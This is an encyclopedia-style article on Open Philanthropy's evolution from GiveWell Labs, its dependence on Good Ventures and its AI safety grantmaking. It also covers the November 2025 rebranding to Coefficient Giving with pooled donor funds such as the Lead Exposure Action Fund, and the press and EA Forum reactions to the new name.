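# Open Philanthropy's change to Coefficient Giving and its multi-donor funds

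## Open Philanthropy and its one main donor, 2011 to early 2025

Coefficient Giving is an American philanthropic organisation that looks for the causes where money can help others most and directs grants to them. Its causes range from malaria to the treatment of farm animals, and it is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it changed its name and turned its grant programmes into funds that several donors can pay into.

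For most of its history, Open Philanthropy served one donor, Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy have close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Much of the public argument about Open Philanthropy takes place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

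### From GiveWell Labs to a separate organisation

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, an arm of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded. By 2011 Karnofsky thought GiveWell's method was too confining. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) explained that GiveWell had chosen its focus areas in advance by guessing where it would find the best charities. GiveWell Labs would instead consider any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on the new arm, and donors had promised at least $1 million for whatever it found, according to the copy of the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong.

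Tuna and Moskovitz had a large fortune but had not decided where to give it. In the Stanford PACS interview, Tuna recalls that most people told them to follow their passions, and that this advice did not help them much. They joined GiveWell in building a separate research project instead of hiring a staff for Good Ventures. Tuna left journalism to work on giving full-time, while Moskovitz continued to run Asana.

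GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, as Karnofsky (2014) announced in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* gives two reasons for the new name. The partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and GiveWell wanted some distance between its own brand, which stood for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor, and a project that was becoming quite different. The Open Philanthropy Project was then "only a brand", and everyone who worked on it was formally part of GiveWell or Good Ventures.

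The Open Philanthropy Project became legally independent of GiveWell on 1 June 2017, after more than a year of preparation (Karnofsky, 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). GiveWell said it sold assets and transferred staff to a new company, the Open Philanthropy Project LLC, with the unanimous approval of the board members who had no conflict of interest. The two organizations have stayed close. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient's, according to GiveWell (2017), and much of the money for global health still goes to charities that GiveWell recommends. Open Philanthropy dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy* page.

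For some years Open Philanthropy had two chief executives. Karnofsky oversaw AI safety, biosecurity and other work aimed at the long-term future, and Alexander Berger oversaw global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. Karnofsky left in April 2024, and Berger now runs the whole organisation. Tuna was president and then chair, with the same responsibilities in both roles. Moskovitz sat on the board.

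### How the arrangement worked

Good Ventures held the money but had no staff. Open Philanthropy's employees chose causes, investigated applicants and recommended grants, which Good Ventures then paid. These recommendations were close to final in practice. One commenter in the EA Forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* recalled that Good Ventures had rejected almost none of the grants referred to it, which is why people said "Open Philanthropy is funding this" even though the money came from Good Ventures.

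Good Ventures could have hired Open Philanthropy's staff directly. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) explained that Open Philanthropy stayed independent in large part because it had always hoped to work with many donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) repeated this explanation when it announced its new name. Berger had described the same long-term plan on the EA Forum in 2024, well before the change, which makes it less likely that the explanation was hindsight. For a decade, the plan had little practical effect beyond some experiments and occasional advice to other donors, because finding enough good grants for Good Ventures took up most of the staff's capacity.

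The staff chose causes using three criteria, which Coefficient Giving still uses as proxies for cost-effectiveness. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts. Other things being equal, a dollar does more good in a cause that receives less. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can contribute to further progress.

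Lead poisoning did well on all three criteria. It accounts for around 1 million deaths a year, similar to tuberculosis or malaria, yet it drew only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding, less than 1% of what either of those diseases received. There was also evidence from Bangladesh that exposure could be reduced. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric there, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Open Philanthropy identified lead as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but then waited for more data, a delay that Tuna told Stanford PACS she regrets. It started its pooled fund for the problem, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, in 2024.

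Researchers cannot measure a fall in the probability of a global catastrophe the way they can measure lead in blood, so for causes of that sort the staff relied more on intermediate goals and on ranking possible grants against one another. Much therefore depended on the judgement of individual grantmakers, and AI safety was one of the causes where it mattered most.

### AI safety giving from 2015

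Open Philanthropy began funding work on the risks of AI in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT. Karnofsky explained why in a 2016 passage that Berger quotes. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. He expected the consequences to be mostly good, but he thought that misuse or a major accident could be catastrophic for the whole world and that few other philanthropists were paying attention.

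That case was strong on importance and neglectedness but much weaker on tractability, as the organisation acknowledged. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls that the early grants felt highly speculative, and that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held the work back. The field was so small that there was little to fund. Open Philanthropy therefore paid mainly for programmes that trained new researchers and for young research centres, and it gave grantees wide freedom to try different approaches.

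Berger's main example is the programme now known as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which prepares people for careers in AI safety research. It started as a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought software engineers needed a summer programme in the subject. Berger dates Open Philanthropy's first grant, of $250,000, to 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. By March 2025 it was training more than 100 researchers a year. A year later, Berger said it ran several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each and accepted 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

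The growth is real, and the first grant was tiny by comparison. However, the funder chose this example after it had succeeded, the alumni figure comes from the programme itself, and Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. The case shows that a small early grant could have enormous results, but not how often such grants did.

By 2024 the giving had spread well beyond training. The staff spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, including whether they can help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. This was part of their funding for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. They also issued their first open call for grant applications in AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards and institutions that guide how AI is built and used. The call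 covered six subjects. Berger found the year's policy results disappointing. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, and an organised lobby against safety regulation had appeared. Berger wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had caused some of the backlash.

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 (the later letter gives $46 million), and in March 2025 Berger called that rate of spending "too slow". He gave two main reasons. First, the organisation had trouble making senior hires. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed these grants, moved to other work in 2024, a search for an experienced outsider failed, and Peter Favaloro took over only late in the year. Second, staff had been disappointed by the returns on earlier technical grants, which made them slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive.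 Also, no one had been clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft.

Good Ventures had the money, but Open Philanthropy lacked people to spend it and, for a time, was not convinced that it should. By the time Berger wrote, Open Philanthropy had an open call for at least $40 million of technical work, and its spending rose steeply during 2025.

### What one donor meant for grantees

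In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, take up no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that fast expansion had stretched it too thin, that each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more. Good Ventures took sole responsibility for the decision, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and told the affected grantees that it did not reflect the value of their work.

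The notice did not list the sub-causes. Berger shared it on the EA Forum as *An update from Good Ventures* and gave one example. Staff had hoped to explore research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures would not fund it. A commenter said Good Ventures would also not fund work on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and, with less certainty, gene editing. Berger also conceded that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

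Moskovitz replied at length in the thread that every grant also required his attention and his willingness to defend it, which he considered scarcer than money. He found this hard to sustain for causes he lacked conviction about, such as insect welfare. "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much," he wrote. Many readers thought the real motive was public relations. Moskovitz thought that explanation was too narrow, although he did say that research on digital minds led people to think of AI safety in terms of "Terminator scenarios".

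Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected most forcefully. He argued that the odd-looking subjects were central to the intellectual community that had produced most of the movement's impact. He also held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the dependence. He had spent years on projects meant to widen the pool of funders, including Lightspeed Grants, and said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and had discouraged him from working on them. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He recalled that money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made it seem that more large donors were on the way, until FTX collapsed in 2022.

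Lightcone began losing funding before the 2024 notice. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and exploratory projects. In a podcast episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that a project now had to pose an obviously low risk to the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

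Other donors filled some of the gaps. Good Ventures had funded much of the recent work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. One contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reported that The Navigation Fund had promised to fund the insect work through 2026, but that other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding.

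In the same thread, Habryka maintained that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the American right. Another commenter replied that a version of this claim was false. Participants offered counterexamples, such as a 2021 grant to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union, but that grant predated the period in question. Better evidence came on 1 October 2025, when Berger wrote that Good Ventures would now support work on digital minds and consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Widening the range implies an earlier limit, so Habryka was at least partly right.

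Grantees could do little about this on their own. One commenter on Berger's post pointed out that a typical grant covers the cost of the work and leaves nothing for finding the next donor. Moskovitz said his power came from the lack of other funders rather than from any formal control, and that he would be happy to leave the board.

### Room for other donors

By March 2025, Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving its founders needed to "spend down", or give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy had been building up its staff and its stock of good grants for ten years to reach that rate. Berger explained that now that it was close to this goal, it could begin to support other donors in earnest. In a 2024 forum post, he also wrote that Good Ventures' retreat from some areas had brought the plan forward, because staff now had grants to recommend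 that their main donor would not fund.

The staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024, and in December Liz Givens joined as the first director of partnerships. Outside donors already supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year. These donors had their own causes and limits, and Berger warned readers against treating Open Philanthropy as a single funder whose grants simply reflected its leaders' priorities. On AI, the most important decision was still whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. Berger called this an open question and said that much would depend on whether his staff could find enough good work to fund.

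## The announcement of November 2025: the reasons, the name and the funds

Open Philanthropy had begun to pool money from several donors before it became Coefficient Giving. It did so through the Lead Exposure Action Fund and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports work to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.

### The reasons for a new name

The organisation's first director of communications, who had joined in summer 2024, explained the decision in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The main reason was that working with other donors had become central to the organisation. The partnerships team had ten people by November 2025, less than a year after its first director arrived. By then, each of the two shared funds had at least $120 million.

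Many outsiders also thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. The director of communications called this a fair assumption, given the organisation's history. But wealthy people have little reason to seek advice from what looks like another couple's private foundation.

Some journalists arrived at meetings thinking Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it was part of the Open Society Foundations, the network George Soros founded. The confusion with OpenAI was awkward because Open Philanthropy funded AI safety work, and more so because it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit lab.

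The last reason concerned the word "Open", which in 2014 stood for openness to many causes and for unusual transparency. At the time, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires, but they found they could not keep this up as the organisation grew. Openness is still one of Coefficient's four operating values, but the director of communications conceded that it was no longer the centre of the organisation's identity.

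Only the growth in outside donors explains the new funds. The other reasons concern how people saw the organisation, which a new name could address without changing how it made grants. The funds didn't need a new name either, since two of them had worked without one. QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which Vox asked Berger what problem the old setup had failed to solve. He replied that there wasn't one and that the change delivered on the original goal of serving many donors, a goal that explains the funds better than the new name.

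When the leadership team met in February 2025, it was undecided between keeping the name "Open Philanthropy" with a refreshed website and rebranding completely. It explored both options, and planned to keep the old name unless it found one it loved. A naming agency then proposed "Coefficient Giving". A coefficient is a number that multiplies another quantity, and the organisation hopes to multiply the effect of its partners' money in the same way. "Co" also refers to collaboration and "efficient" to cost-effectiveness. Staff saw the new name at a retreat in October. The organisation had planned to work with more donors before it chose the name, and would have done so without the change.

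### The argument that philanthropy is an inefficient market

Berger made the case for that plan in Coefficient Giving's essay announcing the change. He began with problems that markets and governments neglect. Drug companies earn little from treating diseases of the poor, and governments of rich countries answer to their own voters. The benefits of basic research are spread too widely for investors to capture. Leading AI companies gain from faster progress, while much of the risk falls on other people. Philanthropy is well placed to fill these gaps, but Berger argued that donors' money rarely goes where it would do the most good.

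He first blamed donors' preferences, writing that most giving goes to causes donors pick because of their own passions or experience. This is plausible and matches the advice Tuna received when she started, but Berger gave no figures. He also argued that even donors who care about cost-effectiveness struggle to find reliable guidance. His best evidence for this is lead poisoning, which received very little philanthropic money for the number of deaths it causes. That gap is striking, but it is a single example selected by Berger's own organisation, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

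Berger's other two points concern the structure of philanthropy. Investors can compare companies by their profits, but donors have no common measure of success. A company that keeps losing money eventually closes, while an ineffective foundation can continue until its money runs out. Both points are hard to dispute, but they also apply to Coefficient. Without a common measure, donors can't easily check whether an adviser's recommendations are better than their own choices. Open Philanthropy had tried to create some feedback with its 2022 Regranting Challenge, which awarded $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, to make grants in areas where they had more expertise. Berger mentioned the experiment but gave no results.

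The last step in the argument is that advising more donors would lead to more and better giving. Berger noted that three in four of the richest US billionaires have so far donated under 5% of their fortunes, and that donors often told his staff they were not confident of finding outstanding opportunities. The first claim shows that a lot of money is left to give. The second is weaker evidence of why it hasn't been given, because people who talk to a philanthropic adviser are more likely than other billionaires to want advice.

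Advice may also fail to change which causes donors support. At a gathering of the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give away most of their wealth, Tuna once encouraged donors to maximise the good they do. An insider recalled in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How the Giving Pledge Pushes Smarter Philanthropy* that this "didn't go over very well". Researchers have not settled the question. The Johnson Center's *Donor Education Research Project 2025* (2023) set out to take three groups of donors through a course and record how their actual giving changed.

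There is better support for the narrower claim that shared staff make giving easier for people who have already decided to give. Anna McKelvey, who joined the lead fund through her family's Alpha Epsilon Fund, gives mainly through shared funds. She said in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice to Other* (2025) that this saves her from competing for talent and duplicating work. Many donors seem to agree, and pooled funds were already popular when Coefficient adopted the form. Bridgespan's *Collaboratives as a Philanthropic Asset Class* counts more than 500 pooled funds and similar bodies, and most of the 300 or so that answered its surveys had started within the previous ten years.

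### What donors can choose

Berger invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, but told the Associated Press that there was no firm minimum. Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us* describes its help to donors as pro bono.

The simplest option is to join a fund. The donor picks a cause and pays in, and Coefficient's staff investigate applicants and choose the grants. Each fund has a web page that names the donors who agree to be listed. Every programme became a fund on the day of the announcement, but some may not yet have had several donors, since Berger wrote only that each "will seek to pool capital".

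Donors who want to make the final decisions themselves can ask for a list of recommended grants. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* gives the example of a private donor who picks AI safety and farm animal welfare grants one by one. Another partner, the Livelihood Impact Fund, takes part in all of Coefficient's grantmaking on economic growth in poorer countries but is selective in two other areas. Donors receive recommendations monthly, quarterly or yearly. They can pay the grantees directly or leave the contracts, payments and reporting to Coefficient.

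A donor who has not settled on a cause can study one first. In early 2025 a philanthropist who had never worked closely on global health asked for help, and staff designed an eight-session course with their own experts and outside specialists. According to Coefficient Giving's *Learning journeys*, it ended with a recommended set of grants for Coefficient's team to manage, so the course also brought Coefficient a client. Donors can also get help with practical matters such as choosing a legal structure, checking grantees and hiring staff.

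These options differ mainly in how much control the donor keeps. Stanford's *Spectrum of Collaboration*, a guide for donors, warns that donors to a fund run by an intermediary may have some influence over the grants but less control. A pooled fund can have ten donors but only one team making decisions, so an applicant whom that team rejects gets nothing from any of them. Individual grant lists reduce dependence on one funder's judgement, although Coefficient's staff still draw up the lists. Berger recommended them for fields where Coefficient thinks a variety of funders is especially important.

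### How the lead fund works

The Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF) is an example of how a shared fund develops. Staff first studied how much harm lead does and how little money went to the problem, then commissioned research where the evidence was weak, such as on lead's effects on education. GiveWell, which was then working with Open Philanthropy on lead, made small grants to test whether anyone could reduce exposure cheaply. One went to Pure Earth, a charity that looked for lead in South Asian spices, and another to the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which worked with Malawi's government on paint. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund* reports that lead paint's share of Malawi's consumer paint market fell from 67% to 24% between 2021 and 2023.

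These results persuaded the staff that the work could succeed on a larger scale. In 2023 they began a four-year strategy to measure lead exposure, reduce its main sources and persuade governments and funders to take the problem more seriously. A donor, Lucinda Southworth, had independently decided to work on lead and suggested a pooled fund. Staff assembled the twelve partners over the following year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds*.

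LEAF opened in September 2024 with $104 million, and commitments later passed $125 million. Good Ventures gave $20 million over four years, about a fifth of the opening amount. The other partners, including the Gates Foundation and the ELMA Foundation, gave more than $80 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *LEAF*. A separate charity, Open Philanthropy Advisors, housed the fund, as InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Advisors* notes.

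The donors chose the cause and backed a strategy, but they do not routinely vote on individual grants. James Snowden, who helped set up the fund, wrote in his EA Forum Q&A, *AMA, James Snowden, Open Philanthropy*, that Open Philanthropy's staff would "manage the allocation of those funds". The staff planned to award all the initial money by the end of 2027.

LEAF has brought much more money into work on lead. Coefficient Giving reports that annual funding rose from under $15 million to over $70 million in the fund's first year, and that 31 governments committed to serious policy action through a partnership that started alongside it. At launch, staff had expected the fund only to roughly double philanthropic spending on lead in low-income countries. The funder's self-reported results measure spending and promises rather than lead in children's blood. Some of the money might have gone to other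 health work if LEAF had not existed.

The case partly supports Berger's wider argument. It shows that donors will trust Coefficient's staff with large sums for a neglected cause. It is weaker evidence that Coefficient can persuade donors to take up such a cause, because Southworth had already chosen lead and the pooled fund was her idea.

### What happened to the AI programmes

The new structure changed very little for applicants working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's 2025 website listed a programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which corresponds to today's Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The fund covers technical AI safety, AI governance and work to bring more people into both fields.

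A second programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, helped people move into work on preventing disasters that could endanger billions. The team had already changed its name once, from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. Its grants now come from two funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund covers projects that focus on AI, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund covers those that cut across several risks, including effective altruism (EA) community work. EA work focused on global health and wellbeing stayed with a third fund, Effective Giving and Careers.

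The capacity-building team kept the same members, structure and work, and it had always funded both AI projects and broader ones. Its director, Eli Rose, appears under the old programme's name in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. The change matters more to donors, because someone who wants to fund training for AI safety researchers but not the EA movement can now join the AI fund without joining the other one.

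### The cost of letting donors choose

The way the funds work is in tension with Berger's argument for them. Berger holds that choosing a cause is a philanthropist's most important decision and that donors often make it badly. Yet donors who join a fund choose the cause themselves, and Coefficient's staff take over only afterwards. Coefficient accepts that this may shift the division of money between causes away from what its staff think best, and says it is comfortable with that.

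How much outside donations change the split between causes depends on how Good Ventures responds. As an invented example, suppose Good Ventures has $800 million to give, Coefficient's staff think all the money should be divided equally between AI and global health, and outside donors then put $100 million into the AI fund.

| Invented example | AI | Global health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures alone | $400m | $400m | $800m |
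| Outside donors add $100m to AI, and Good Ventures changes nothing | $500m | $400m | $900m |
| Outside donors add $100m to AI, and Good Ventures rebalances | $450m | $450m | $900m |

If Good Ventures changes nothing, AI gets the full $100 million but ends up with 56% of the total. If Good Ventures rebalances, it moves $50 million of its own giving from AI to health, leaving $350 million for AI. The staff then get the split they wanted, but the outside donors have in effect paid for $50 million of health grants, and they might object if they knew.

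Rebalancing also has a limit. Let *B* be Good Ventures' budget, *x* the outside money for a cause and *s* the share of all money that the staff want that cause to have. To reach that share, Good Ventures must give the cause *s*(*B* + *x*) − *x*, which falls to zero when *x* reaches *sB*/(1 − *s*), or $800 million in this example. If outside donors gave more than that to AI, Good Ventures could not restore an equal split even by giving its whole budget to health.

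Coefficient expected to continue all the work that Good Ventures had been funding, and it expected Good Ventures to keep giving more. This makes cuts unlikely. But a funder with a growing budget can rebalance without cutting anything, by increasing funding for one cause more slowly than it otherwise would have. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

So far, outside donors have mostly favoured global health, but that could change. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient was expected to become one of the main channels for new fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI. If these donors prefer AI safety, their money would pull the division of funding towards it, possibly much more strongly than earlier donations have pulled it towards global health.

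### How much outside donors give

Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). In 2025 they gave over $200 million, out of more than $1 billion in total. Their share rose from about 15% to about 20%.

Good Ventures still accounted for most of the growth. Coefficient Giving reported that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of roughly $650 million. On these rounded figures, annual giving rose by about $100 million from outside donors and about $250 million from Good Ventures. Outside donors' giving for 2025 had already passed $200 million by the day of the announcement, so most of it came before the new name. The rebrand therefore cannot explain those totals, though it may attract more donors in future.

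With the announcement, the organisation also changed how it publishes its grants. Open Philanthropy had kept one central database, but on the new website each fund has its own set of "featured grants". LEAF's grants were already listed separately. Open Philanthropy treated LEAF as a grantee that made grants of its own, so the central database showed Good Ventures' $20 million contribution, while LEAF's website listed the grants the fund made. The new arrangement suits donors interested in one cause, but it makes it harder to add up spending on AI safety, because the relevant grants may now be spread over two funds and the featured lists may be incomplete.

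## Reactions in the press and on the EA Forum

The launch drew modest press coverage, much of it about the offer to new donors. A month later, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* (Klemin, 2025) listed coverage by the Associated Press, Vox, Forbes and Inside Philanthropy. On the EA Forum, readers mostly discussed whether they liked the name.

### The launch coverage

The Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025) focused more on the free advice now available to rich donors than on the new name. Berger told the reporter that Coefficient would be "a little bit more opinionated" than other philanthropic consultants about where a dollar goes furthest. He was especially interested in donors willing to fund complicated or hard-to-explain work.

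According to the article's section on effective altruism, many members of the movement would fund malaria prevention before an American food bank, and most do not think opposing authoritarianism or racism is the best use of charitable money. Tuna said that most of Coefficient's funding partners were not part of the movement. She added, "There isn't one right answer about how to do the most good."

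The Associated Press (AP) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $580 million on AI safety. Tuna said that biased systems and lost jobs deserved attention, but that her organisation was better placed to work on the safety of increasingly capable AI. The reporter also quoted Berger's 2024 claim that policymakers would have responded to chatbots more slowly without the organisation's AI grantees. The article quoted no critics, although a sceptic of AI safety funding could have challenged this large claim of political influence. The Lilly Endowment, itself a large foundation, helps pay for the AP's philanthropy coverage, although the AP takes sole responsibility for the content.

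Vox interviewed Berger and treated the move from one main donor to many as the news. In a warm introduction, which QOSHE reproduces, Vox presented Open Philanthropy as one of the few funders with enough money and discipline to make real progress on major global problems, and credited it with backing projects that had saved an estimated 100,000 lives. Vox also described the organisation as "inescapably associated" with effective altruism. The topics included how the pooled funds would make decisions and how Coefficient weighs AI against global health. An interview with a chief executive leaves little room for outside critics, but Vox opened with a fair challenge, asking what problem the old arrangement had failed to solve.

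Forbes began with the history of Tuna and Moskovitz, who "took an effective altruist's view of things" in deciding how to give away a fortune of some $20 billion, according to the extract in Good Ventures' *In the News*. The couple funded groups as different as the Malaria Consortium and the Center for AI Safety, largely alone. The extract ends with "And that was never really the idea," which matches Berger's own explanation. Ground News' *One Of The World's Biggest Nonprofits Is Changing Its Name* (2025) has the same opening. Its headline is slightly wrong, because Coefficient is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits, as the Associated Press reported.

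Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, printed a statement from Tuna. In the passage that Good Ventures reproduces, she praises Coefficient's "rigorous, analytical approach" and welcomes its expansion to more donors.

Scott Alexander joked about the name change on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a post of 10 December 2025, which the archive page *Coefficient Giving* quotes, he recalled that the medieval philosopher Maimonides thought anonymous charity especially praiseworthy. Surely, he wrote, it also counts if you spend $5 billion building a great reputation and then change your name "so that nobody knows who you are anymore".

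The joke had some truth in it. In April 2026 a message from Coefficient on the same blog still included the words "formerly Open Philanthropy". A columnist for the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay wrote in 2026 that many people still thought of the organisation by its old name.

### The EA Forum thread

Aaron Gertler announced the change on the EA Forum for Coefficient Giving and answered the questions he expected. His answer to whether the organisation's relationship with effective altruism would change was "Nope." He said that Coefficient still saw the movement as a community that shared many of its goals, and that it would keep funding groups that help the movement grow, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. He also said that the change would not affect funding for the community, and that donors' choices might shift money between causes.

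None of the 40 comments were about this. Thirty-two were about the new name or names in general, and the other eight were about how to use the Forum's voting buttons.

In the most popular comment, which scored 45, Nick Laing said the reasons for a change made sense, but he found "coefficient" a nerdy, complicated word that most people do not understand. Agnes Stenlund agreed in a comment that scored 36. She distrusted any name that needs a long explanation, because most people will never hear the explanation, and said she would be more optimistic if she knew someone had tested the name on its target audience. In a later comment that scored 28, Laing called the name "a bit nerdy and clunky".

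David Nash asked whether broad appeal mattered if Coefficient was mainly looking for multimillionaires (18 points). The commenter titotal replied that most multimillionaires "are not into clunky nerd stuff" either (10 points). Nash thought donors would care more about their peers' opinion than the public's. Toby Tremlett argued that a name only has to be distinct and memorable, since people learn what an organisation does soon after they hear of it (4 points).

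The three highest-scoring comments in the Forum thread all came from people who disliked the name. Scores are only a rough guide to opinion, because some users' votes count for more than others' and early comments have longer to collect votes. The underlying disagreement was about how rich donors would react, and nobody offered evidence on that.

Nobody answered Stenlund's question about testing. Gertler replied only once in the thread, on another subject. According to QOSHE, Berger had told Vox that when the team came across the word, "we were just like, oh, that's really good", but this remark doesn't show whether anyone tried the name on donors.

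By then it was probably too late to choose another name. When titotal argued that switching to a better name so early would cost almost nothing, Angelina Li pointed out that Coefficient had already built its new websites and given interviews. Eleven days after the announcement, Grayden complained, speaking generally, that organisations in the movement change their names far too often. Each change costs money, loses recognition and confuses people. Laing and another commenter, Jason, offered the charity incubator Ambitious Impact as an exception, since its work had outgrown its old name. Open Philanthropy had a similar reason to change its name, since some people mistook it for part of OpenAI.

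The announcement scored 130, but that doesn't measure approval, because the Forum lets readers vote separately on whether a post is worth reading and whether they agree with it. Some had voted "disagree", and Larks wondered how anyone could disagree with an announcement. Jason answered, in a comment that scored 25, that such a post implies the decision was a good one. Michael Dickens said he would both upvote and vote "disagree" on important news of a decision he opposed. Laing had done this with the announcement. Gertler replied once, in this exchange, joking that the core point of the post "is, in fact, true!"

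Nobody in the thread asked how much influence outside donors would have over Coefficient's priorities, or what would happen to AI grants. This is surprising, because the 2024 thread about Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes included a long argument about the dangers of relying on one funder. The most likely explanation is that some grantees were losing money in 2024, whereas this time Gertler had just told readers that existing work would continue. His remark about donors shifting money between causes deserved more attention.

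In a separate online discussion, one reader regretted the loss of the "radical transparency" that had first attracted them to Open Philanthropy. That loss had little to do with the new name, since Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant by 2016. Karnofsky explained that year that publishing so much had greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than the staff had once thought.

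### Distance from effective altruism

Coefficient had a motive to play down its ties to effective altruism, because it wanted donors from outside the movement and the movement's reputation had suffered. In 2024, many Forum readers already suspected that Good Ventures had dropped some unusual causes to protect its public image. In its launch press release, Coefficient named three funds as examples: Science and Global Health R&D, Global Aid Policy, and Abundance & Growth. The examples did not include the AI fund or either of the two funds that support effective altruism. This could reflect caution about controversial subjects, but outside donors had so far given mostly to global health, so Coefficient may instead have chosen the examples most useful for attracting more donors.

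The case against this reading is stronger. The name "Open Philanthropy" did not mention effective altruism either, so the change did not remove a label. Seven weeks before the announcement, Berger had said that Good Ventures would again consider funding research on digital minds, one of the stranger-sounding subjects it had stopped funding. A funder trying to look conventional would be unlikely to return to it then. If Coefficient did hope to shed the association, it failed immediately, because the Associated Press, Vox and Forbes all mentioned effective altruism in their stories about the launch. A separate Forbes profile of Tuna also introduced her as "influenced by effective altruist ideas".

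Outside commentators offered different explanations for the name change. Alexander, in the post that *Coefficient Giving* quotes, passed on a rumour that the staff were tired of people confusing them with OpenAI's nonprofit. Coefficient had openly given that confusion as one of its reasons. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors and calls Coefficient "left-of-center", interpreted the change as an attempt to separate the organisation's newer grantmaking from the original Open Philanthropy Project. It cited Coefficient's account of the name, which gives a different main reason. The profile also noted that Good Ventures still did all its grantmaking through Coefficient, which is hard to reconcile with such a separation.

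Berger was franker about the movement's reputation in September 2026, ten months after the launch, when Smith asked him about the "effective altruist" label. He said it had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many reputational hits. He still thought the movement's goal of using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible was "pretty core" to Coefficient's work. But he said no community had a monopoly on doing good well, and that many of his staff came from elsewhere. He added, "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure."

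Berger's comments are consistent with what Gertler wrote in November 2025, when he promised that the relationship and the funding would continue. Berger confirmed that the funding had continued. Neither man said that Coefficient would call itself an effective altruist organisation. Coefficient seems to keep some distance from the label while still funding much of what effective altruism stands for.

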